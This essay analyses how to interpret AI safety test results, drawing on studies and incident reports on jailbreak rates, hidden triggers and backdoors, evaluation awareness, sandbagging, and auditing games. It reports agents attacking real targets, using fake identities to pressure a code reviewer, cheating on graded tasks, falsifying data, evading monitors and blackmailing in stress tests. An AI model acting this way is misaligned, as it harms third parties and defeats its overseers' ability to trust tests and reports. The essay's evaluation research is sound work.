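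Two other groups have found large differences between short and long tests. Cisco attacked 15 proprietary models from five companies. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks over several turns succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open models, which gave safe responses 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, but those scores didn't reliably predict how the models behaved later in the conversation. In both studies the user was trying to cause a failure, so the results apply more to deliberate attacks than to long conversations in general.

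Refusal rates may measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide will get a perfect refusal score but fail to help a person in a crisis. Many questions about biology and cybersecurity have legitimate uses, so Anthropic wants developers to measure both harmful help and needless refusals. Even when a test measures the right thing, the scoring can be wrong. An automated judge may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though the answer also includes the harmful information. Anthropic therefore recommends checking automated judges against human experts.

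### Triggers that tests rarely meet

Test inputs can also resemble real ones overall but leave out the few that matter. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads. A customer in a snowy region will drive on such roads every day, so the tests may be almost worthless to that customer even if they are accurate about driving in general.

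In black-box testing, testers see only a model's outputs, not its internal workings. Two models, one safe and one unsafe, could behave identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, that cause the unsafe model to do harm. If a test doesn't include a trigger, both models produce the same results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers. By the same formula as for rare failures, m independent tests will all miss the triggers with probability (1 − ε)^m. If one test input in 10,000 is a trigger and the testers run 1,000 tests, this is

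0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905

So they will miss the trigger about 90% of the time. They would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

But a trigger can be rare in tests and common in use. Suppose that triggers make up 10% of real inputs and the unsafe model does harm on every one. Its rate of harm in use is 10% and the safe model's is zero, yet 1,000 tests will usually look the same for both. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the rate from such tests must have, for at least one of the two models, an average error of at least

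(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where δ is the share of real inputs that are triggers and L is how much more harm the unsafe model does on a trigger than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, δ is 0.1 and L is 1, so the error is at least 2.3 percentage points. Cleverer statistics can't remove it, because the information isn't in the data.

Testers may be unlikely to find a model's triggers even if they choose each input in light of earlier answers. Srivastava constructs a set of models whose triggers are scattered so unpredictably that every input a tester could choose has the same probability, ε, of being one. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of finding a trigger is still at most 10%. The harm is limited, however, because triggers in this construction are on average just as rare in use as in testing. To make a trigger common in use but practically impossible for any tester to find, someone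 needs secret information that the testers lack, such as a cryptographic key.

All these results concern the worst case. Srivastava says they don't imply that models trained in the usual way have hidden triggers of this kind. In many ordinary cases, testers can guess which conditions matter. If they suspect snow is a problem, they can run 1,000 tests in snow, and the trigger is no longer rare in the tests. The results are most troubling when nobody has thought of the relevant condition.

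For stronger assurance, Srivastava recommends combining black-box tests with limits on the model's design, safeguards during training, interpretability methods (which examine the model's internal workings), and monitoring after release. In the same preprint, Srivastava also calculates how many samples a tester would need to detect triggers with an internal probe. This calculation deserves less trust than the black-box argument because Srivastava replaces one answer with a larger one midway through the proof, and because the method requires a probe of known accuracy and samples of real use, which a developer usually won't have before release.

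### Effort and persistence

Project Naptime's success with GPT-4 Turbo showed how badly weak elicitation can mislead, and developers do not always explain why they think theirs was strong enough. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 LessWrong forum post, argues that companies publish strong-looking capability results but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. Developers do sometimes admit that their elicitation was weak. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi notes that Anthropic considered that model under-elicited on a test of whether it could time harmful actions strategically, enough to undermine confidence in the result.

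Developers can reply that many tests are harsher than real use. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version, and built other tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Some tests also account for attackers who keep trying. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help on every attempt. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, hid instructions in material that an agent reads and tried up to 15 such attacks per scenario. It estimated that at least one would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

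For the kinds of attack tested, the testers may well have used stronger elicitation than most users could manage. It is harder for evaluators to match the time users have with a model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, whereas users have as long as the model stays available.

### Different versions of the model

Testers often work on a version that differs from the one people will use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the evaluator METR received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stricter safeguards on Fable, so a result about safeguards on one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Models can also change after release. OpenAI warns that its comparison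 scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

When testers want an upper estimate of capability, a stronger early version is useful because the released model is probably no more capable. A model's propensity to misbehave is harder to predict, since later training could increase or decrease it. The most direct remedy is to repeat the important tests on the final version and again after major updates. This is easier with automated tests, but a study with human participants can't be repeated every few weeks.

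### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Researchers usually measure this awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and counting how often the model mentions a test.

In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo's tests produced much higher rates. At very high reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples expressed awareness, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort.

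These figures could be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and concedes that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

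OpenAI accordingly limits what it claims from its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. It advises treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like tests whose questions leaked into the training data. In one evaluation, it gave models extremely difficult hacking challenges and planted a forbidden shortcut. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time at maximum effort, and Astra never did. On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to stress that finding no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

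Apollo was even more cautious. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the model's high awareness and the short testing period. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

One way to test this worry is to exclude the tasks on which either model expressed awareness of being tested. When OpenAI did this for its coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that expressed awareness explains Astra's advantage, but awareness that the models didn't express could still explain it.

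Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, these failures are weaker evidence of danger in real use.

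A model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't always explain its harmful actions. Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents in which its models took offensive actions while working on exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which discusses the later GPT-6.2 models, reports a newer study of whether models respect warnings they encounter while working. Models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. This suggests that a test may give the wrong rate of misbehaviour and still rank models correctly. "Safer than the last model" is therefore easier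 to support than "fails less than 1% of the time". But the study covered only one kind of behaviour, and OpenAI's system card describes its own test of respecting warnings as mostly low-stakes. A model with something serious to hide might behave differently.

Developers are also trying to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added features for this purpose to an automated auditing tool, along with 70 new scenarios. OpenAI checked the realism of its coding simulation by asking a model to pick the real conversation out of a pair. The model mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference. Making tests more realistic probably deserves more effort than adding more of them. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, all its results share a common cause, which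 limits how much additional results can reveal.

### Deliberate underperformance

In capability tests, the corresponding worry is that a model will hide what it can do. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's risk report suggests that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring, or because someone told it to.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of underperformance or refusal. According to thezvi, the company thought it unlikely that a model would underperform without ever mentioning this in its reasoning. He doubts that developers can rely on this for long, and the results for Astra support him. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform without being detected. Because these findings come largely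 from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, they show that Astra is able to do this but aren't evidence that it does so on its own. They still make a transcript without signs of underperformance weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Blind searches for planted faults

The most direct way to check whether testers would catch a hidden fault is to plant one and see whether they find it, which is called a positive control. In blind exercises, or auditing games, the testers don't know what the planted fault is.

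Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit biases in the automated systems that score answers during training. For instance, the model learned that those systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and didn't find it. Four teams are too few for a precise detection rate (the exact 95% confidence interval for three out of four is 19% to 99%), but the pattern fits Srivastava's argument that testers need more than outputs.

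*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Further training on the task brought out the underperforming models' full abilities, even with a single correct example. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The technique is therefore more useful for finding out what a model can do than for detecting deception.

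Whether such rates apply to natural faults is uncertain. A planted fault may be easier to find, because its makers usually add it with brief, narrow training that could leave traces. It may also be harder to find, because its makers sometimes try to hide it from the auditors, while most natural faults are accidents that nobody has tried to hide.

Of the faults that arise naturally, researchers worry most about a model having its own goals and hiding them. Redwood Research suggests that such goals might survive training only in a model with strong covert abilities. If so, the models that most need to be detected would be better at hiding than the ones in these exercises, and the detection rate would be lower in real use. Redwood argues that neither auditing games nor current capability evaluations strongly support companies' claims that their assessments are reliable. Anthropic made such a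 claim when it concluded, with only moderate confidence, that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown propensities that would increase risk.

Developers can also use known natural faults to check whether a test works. OpenAI built its test with the forbidden shortcut after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had planted Sol's tendency to cheat, and the test caught it more than half the time, which makes Astra's clean result on the same test more informative. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, so Sol's result can't show how often testers would find a natural fault that nobody has noticed yet.

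## What a failed test shows, and what retesting shows after a fix

Suppose the model in the example did well in area A but failed once in area B, cyberattacks. In one of 520 trials, it wrote working attack code that it should have refused to write. A reader could draw any of three conclusions:

- The model can write such code (a claim about ability).
- It writes such code at a dangerous rate under the conditions of the test (a claim about rate).
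- It would write such code for the people who will use it (a claim about use).

These claims need different evidence, and people who argue over a failed test often have different ones in mind.

A single failure can nearly settle whether a model has the ability being tested if the testers can reproduce it, while a clean result hardly changes the odds. The main remaining doubt after a reproduced failure is that it's a false positive, for example because an automated judge misread the answer or the code doesn't run. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of a reproduced failure as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports such a failure from a model without the ability. If ε is 1%, the failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100.

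Comparing bits does not show that failures always outweigh clean results. A factor of 100 from a failure is 6.6 bits, while a clean result on 520 prompts may carry only 0.375 bits about a model's failure rate. The first number is about eighteen times the second, but Kaur rejects this kind of comparison because the first is about ability and the second is about rate.

### One failure in 520 trials

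To weigh a failure as evidence about the rate, compare how probable exactly one failure is for an unsafe model and for an acceptably safe one. With the same symbols as for a clean result, the likelihood ratio is:

(p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

The first part comes from the failure itself, and the second from the n − 1 trials in which nothing went wrong.

If the dangerous rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, the failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and the 519 passes multiply them by 0.77. Together they multiply the odds by 1.54, which is 0.625 bits of evidence that the model is unsafe. A clean result would have given 0.375 bits of evidence that it is safe. Someone who began with even odds would end at a 61% probability that the model is unsafe, so one failure, like a clean result, should change few people's conclusions.

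If the dangerous rate is 1%, one failure in 520 is evidence that the model is safe. On average, an unsafe model would fail about five times and a safe one between two and three times. The unsafe model would produce exactly one failure 2.8% of the time, compared with 19% for the safe one. Starting from even odds, one failure therefore lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to about 13%. By the same calculation, it takes at least four failures before the model is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

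The table shows how each result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe, if the acceptable rate is always half the dangerous one.

| Dangerous rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Each figure on the right is about twice the one beside it, because the failure always doubles the odds. The other 519 trials lower the odds by an amount that differs from row to row. At a dangerous rate of about 0.27%, the two effects cancel, and one failure in 520 trials is no evidence at all.

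Readers can't estimate how often a model fails without knowing how many trials were run. A red team that publishes one striking transcript and doesn't say how many attempts it made has supported only the claim that the model can fail in that way.

### Why one severe failure can be enough

In Kaur's comparison, one failure can at most double the odds that a model is unsafe, because the unsafe model fails only twice as often as the safe one. Those hypotheses make sense for rude replies or minor policy breaches, where a developer wants to know whether the new model has halved the failure rate, but they are strange for pathogen recipes, because nobody would accept a model that supplied one once in every 2,000 attempts.

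For a catastrophic harm, the acceptable rate might be one in a million. If the dangerous rate is still one in a thousand, Kaur's formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 600 for a single failure in 520 trials. The ratio is this large because a model with an acceptable rate would almost never fail in so short a test.

Severity also changes how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose a developer thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Under the decision rule Kaur uses, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 in 100. If the odds before the test were 1 in 150, a likelihood ratio of only 1.54 raises them to about 1 in 97, so the developer should wait. Weak evidence can therefore change a decision that was already close.

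### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Real failures rarely come as neat, independent trials. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

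AISI is confident only that a model can behave this way. It calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but says it cannot yet tell how likely it would be in other settings.

The numbers are hard to turn into a failure rate. AISI counted 19 actions, but they came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 separate failures. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

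The other five models had no failures in 44 runs, about nine per model. Nine runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

It is even harder to tell whether agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and some of the task instructions contained an error. Anyone who discounts the failures because of one of these conditions is claiming that the condition caused them, and needs evidence that the failures stop when that condition is removed.

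### An unrealistic scenario

Critics often say that a test was too contrived to show anything about real use. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports how two Anthropic researchers answered this criticism of a study in which models resorted to blackmail. Lynch described closing off the model's options until the harmful one looked best. He added that nobody had told the model to choose it, and that it could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger said the team had been very open that this was a stress test and did not represent normal use. Their defence works for the claim that models are able to blackmail, and they weren't claiming that models do so in normal use.

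To justify discounting such a failure, someone would have to make the scenario more realistic step by step and show that the behaviour fades. This can be difficult, as it is for the simulated hacking challenges in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. AISI set up the challenges so that earlier attempts had already failed, and other language models produced the responses to Astra's actions. The obvious reason to discount the attacks is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and it may attack only when that suspicion is correct.

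OpenAI's system card gives a reason not to rely on this. In earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they acted outside their permitted scope. A model that will attack anything it believes to be fake is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. AISI had begun further experiments to find out how much the suspicion influenced Astra.

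The test was also unrealistic because no human was there to answer the model. Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of a group of runs selected as likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. A real user might well have said no. That is a fair reason to discount the failures when someone is supervising the agent, but not when it is left to work overnight.

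Help Net Security also reports results AISI published on September 28, in which Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Neither account explains why 29.2% is so much higher than 60 in 499 (12%), so each figure is best read as the rate under one procedure.

### Safeguards switched off

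AISI says the public does not get these models with both open internet access and disabled classifiers, and OpenAI makes a similar point about several of its own tests. A developer can reasonably say that failures in such tests exaggerate the danger to the public, but it should measure by how much.

OpenAI did this in a set of simulated workplace tasks. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Astra had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than Sol with or without the policy, but the improvement in Sol could not be assumed to carry over to Astra.

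The protections must also be in place wherever the model runs. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models inside a developer's own test, and AISI's incident happened in a government laboratory. For people who use models in such places, a failed test without safeguards may be a fairly direct warning. AISI expects OpenAI's standard safeguards to block attacks like Astra's. But according to Help Net Security, AISI also says isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

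### A mistake in the test

Test errors matter in different ways depending on the claim. In some of AISI's 122 runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But agents misbehaved in the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the error explains only part of the behaviour.

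The mistake behind Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents was more serious. In all four, Claude was working on an exercise from the same outside partner and was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. An agent that has been told its targets are fake has much less reason to hold back, so these failures are weaker evidence that it would knowingly attack real ones. However, in the edited transcripts described earlier, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the text made it clearer that the situation was real, so the false instructions are only a partial excuse.

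Anthropic then searched its other transcripts for similar cases. One scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This suggests that the behaviour is rare, though the reviewer was itself a Claude model, and most of those transcripts may have offered no comparable opportunity to cause harm.

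An error can also make a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's hardest simulated network test, Zero Energy, models started further inside the network than its designers intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end, while Sol completed none. These results show what the Astra models can do once they have a foothold, but not that either could break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

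### Cheating, and METR's three readings

A model can spoil a test by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it.

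The estimate depends enormously on what one does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Counting runs in which the model took a shortcut as failures can make it look too weak, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval becomes so wide. METR considers none of these three methods a robust measurement.

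In a test of dangerous capability, a low score is the favourable result, so counting cheating as failure makes the model look safer. A developer could check the low score by closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks. If Sol still failed, the low estimate would be about right. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the test.

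Cheating may undermine a claim about a model's ability, but it is also another kind of failure because, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes, a model that reaches its goals by unauthorised means may cause harm in use. AISI counted any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action towards the goal as cheating, and found that every model it tested cheated at least some of the time on its cyber evaluations. The rate for Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). METR thinks that the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so readers should check whether the instructions made the rule clear. Breaking a clear rule is stronger evidence of a bad inclination than exploiting a gap the instructions didn't mention.

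### Passing the same test after a fix

A developer that can't discount a failure will usually change something and test again. What a pass shows depends on what changed. AISI responded to its incident with finer controls on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable as intended. If agents now complete the same challenge without attacking anyone, that is good evidence that the controls work, but very little evidence about whether Mythos 5 would still attack someone if it could.

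Retraining a model after it fails a test may remove the cause of the failure or may only teach the model to handle the cases in the test. Kaur distinguishes structural safety, in which a model reliably avoids a kind of harm, from behavioural safety, in which it refuses particular wordings. A model with only behavioural safety may refuse a request in English but comply when someone translates it, encodes it, puts it in the past tense or turns it into role-play.

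If a test detects 90% of faults and gives no false alarms, a first-time pass cuts the odds of a fault to a tenth of what they were before the test.

Now suppose the model fails, so the fault is certainly there, and the developer trains it on the failed cases. There is perhaps an even chance that this training removed the cause. If it didn't, the model will still pass the same test, say, 95% of the time, because it was trained on those cases. A pass then lowers the probability of the fault from 50% to only about 49%. The developer can truthfully report in both cases that the model passed, but a pass after this training is almost no evidence that the fault is gone.

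The more often a faulty model is retested, the more likely it is to pass at least once. If each round of fixes leaves the model faulty but with an independent 20% chance of passing, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. A report of a retest should therefore give the number of rounds.

Training against a visible fault might teach the model to hide it. METR was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

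Under this argument, fewer failures are still good news if the testers can see what the model is doing as well as they could before. With Astra, failures fell on most of OpenAI's tests, but the model's reasoning also became less revealing, and it showed more awareness of being tested. The improvement may therefore be partly real and partly concealment, and testers can't tell how much is which from the failure rates. METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

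### Held-out tests and variants

A held-out test is one that the developer didn't use when making the fix. In the last example, suppose a held-out test had an 80% chance of catching a model that had only learned the old cases. Passing it would lower the probability of the fault from 50% to about 17%, well below the earlier 49%.

OpenAI uses both kinds. It reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer work. This is worth doing because if they still work, the fix has failed. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions date from after Astra's training ended. In one, a second model had just refused permission for an action, and Sol tried to get around the refusal 5% of the time while Astra never did. In the other, which used warnings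 from the environment, Astra failed 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol.

OpenAI built the test with the forbidden shortcut after the Hugging Face attack. The company says it did not train Astra on imitations of the test or the incident, although Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's perfect record on the test is therefore better evidence than a pass on the original cases, but the test covered only two planted services in one kind of hacking challenge.

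Like OpenAI's test, AISI's simulation gave the model a very hard cyber task and a way to cheat by attacking something outside the task's scope, but this time the target was on the internet. Only Sol attacked the shortcut on OpenAI's test, whereas Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol on AISI's.

Skill may explain part of that reversal, since a weaker model could try a complicated attack and fail to finish it. Astra's doubts about whether the environment was real may explain more of it. Still, AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than Sol, and a reader who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected the opposite. OpenAI's changes between the two models did not produce a general reluctance to attack outside targets.

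Kaur recommends that developers report how consistently a model behaves when the same request is reworded, and how much better unfamiliar attacks work than familiar ones. She also wants independent bodies to keep some tests under controlled access, because public tests lose their value as developers train on them. Even a private test is no longer held out once a developer has seen the failures and changed the model in response, so the next round needs new material.

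### Finding the cause

Testers can write endless variants of a test, and they can use a diagnosis of the failure to choose which ones to try. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, misbehaviour usually came from overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. If the same tendency causes the cyberattacks, Astra should attack much less often when the instructions rule out the internet. AISI's simulation supports this prediction, since Astra attacked in only 2 of the 500 runs with such instructions.

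This is good support for the diagnosis and a useful fix for anyone running a cyber test. But it relies on someone remembering to write the rule. If the underlying tendency remains, the model may obey the ban on internet access and still do something else that nobody thought to forbid. Testers can check for a deeper fix by leaving the limits unstated, as people usually do, and seeing whether the model works them out. The two remaining failures also need an explanation, since an explicit rule should have prevented them if unclear permission were the only problem.

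AISI built its simulation from known incidents and thinks the method can be scaled up. According to Help Net Security, AISI also warns that fully assessing a model requires finding new kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, which it calls an urgent open question. Diagnosing the last incident helps prevent failures with the same cause, but protects much less against others.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

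A developer can also respond to an unfavourable result by not releasing the model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections may not be enough for future models, though this seems to be the outlet's own interpretation.

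OpenAI had decided differently about GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. It released that model with AISI's 60 failures reported in the system card, relying in part on safeguards that AISI had switched off. GPT-6.1 may have failed more often or in more serious ways, or the summer's incidents may have made OpenAI less willing to discount this kind of failure. Either would be a legitimate reason to decide differently, but the press reports don't make clear which explanation is right.

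Shelving a model also removes the temptation to patch it until it passes, but the same difficulty arises with its successor. GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared by the time of AISI's Zero Energy test, which measured the model's hacking ability, not whether it stays within its scope. If GPT-6.2 did well on the internal tests that GPT-6.1 failed, that alone would be weak evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI could explain why GPT-6.1 overstepped, and if GPT-6.2 stayed within its scope on tests that outsiders wrote after its training finished.

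## What results in tested areas imply about untested ones

In the five-area example, evaluators have tested A (help with biological weapons) and B (cyberattacks), but nobody has tested C (nuclear and radiological weapons), D (mass persuasion) or E (unauthorised actions by an agent). Results in A and B, however good or bad, should change a reader's view of the other three only if the areas share causes.

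Some causes plausibly affect results in both tested and untested areas. A model that is more capable in general will probably be better at biology, hacking and persuasion. One training process teaches the model how to behave in every area, so poor training could make it unreliable in all of them. A developer who was careless in one area was probably careless in others too. The stronger these shared causes are, the more a reader can infer about untested areas from tested ones.

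### Five areas with nothing in common

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each area has a 20% chance of a serious fault. A test detects a fault 80% of the time when there is one, and never raises a false alarm. The tests in areas A and B both found no faults.

The chance that A has a fault and the test missed it was 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that A has no fault was 0.8. After a clean result, the probability of a fault in A is therefore 0.04/0.84, or about 4.8%. The same goes for B.

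If the areas are independent, even the best possible results in the two tested areas leave C, D and E each with a 20% chance of a serious fault. The chance that all three are free of serious faults is 0.8³ = 0.512, so there is a 49% chance that at least one of them has a serious fault.

### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose the model's training was equally likely to have been sound or unsound. Each area has a 5% chance of a fault if the training was sound and a 35% chance if it was unsound. Before any testing, the overall chance of a fault in each area is still 20%.

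If the training was sound, a test comes back clean with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.96, and two tests with probability 0.96² = 0.9216. If it was unsound, the figures are 1 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.72² = 0.5184. After two clean results:

probability that training was unsound = 0.5184/(0.5184 + 0.9216) = 0.36

probability of a fault in C = 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.35 = 0.158

So C falls from 20% to 15.8%, as do D and E. If the test in A finds a fault instead, and B has no result yet:

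probability that training was unsound = 0.28/(0.28 + 0.04) = 0.875

probability of a fault in C = 0.125 × 0.05 + 0.875 × 0.35 = 0.3125

| Results so far | Training was unsound | Fault in each untested area (C, D, E) | At least one fault among C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| A and B clean | 36% | 15.8% | 35% |
| Fault in A, no result in B | 87.5% | 31.3% | 65% |
| Fault in A, B clean | 84% | 30.2% | 63% |

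One failure changes the estimate for C far more than two clean results do, because failures are less common. Before testing A, a reader should expect a clean result 84% of the time and a failure 16% of the time. Weighted by these probabilities, the possible changes to the estimate for C must average to zero, since a reader who expected the test to raise the estimate should have raised it already. The rarer result therefore has to move the estimate further. A clean result in A alone lowers the estimate for C by 2.1 percentage points, and a failure raises it by 11.3.

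This depends on the numbers. If sound training left faults in 65% of areas and unsound training in 95%, most tests would find a fault. A clean result in A would lower the probability of a fault in C from 80% to 75%, and a failure would raise it by less than 3 percentage points.

Better tests of A and B wouldn't lower the chance of a fault in C by much. Even if they caught every fault, two clean results would only bring it down to 14.6%. Clean results in other areas could never bring it below 5%, because even sound training leaves a fault in 5% of areas. A single clean test of C itself, no better than the tests of A and B, would lower it from 15.8% to 3.6%.

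The example also assumes that A and B are typical areas and that the two tests miss faults independently. If the developer trained the model specifically to pass in A and B, clean results there are likely whether or not the rest of the training was sound, so the figure for C stays close to 20%. The tests may also miss the same faults, for instance if the model recognises both tests, and then the second clean result adds little evidence to the first.

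### Narrow training with broad effects

The most direct way to find out whether faults share causes is to create one and look for others. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, suggests that a failure in one area can be a warning about areas that look unrelated.

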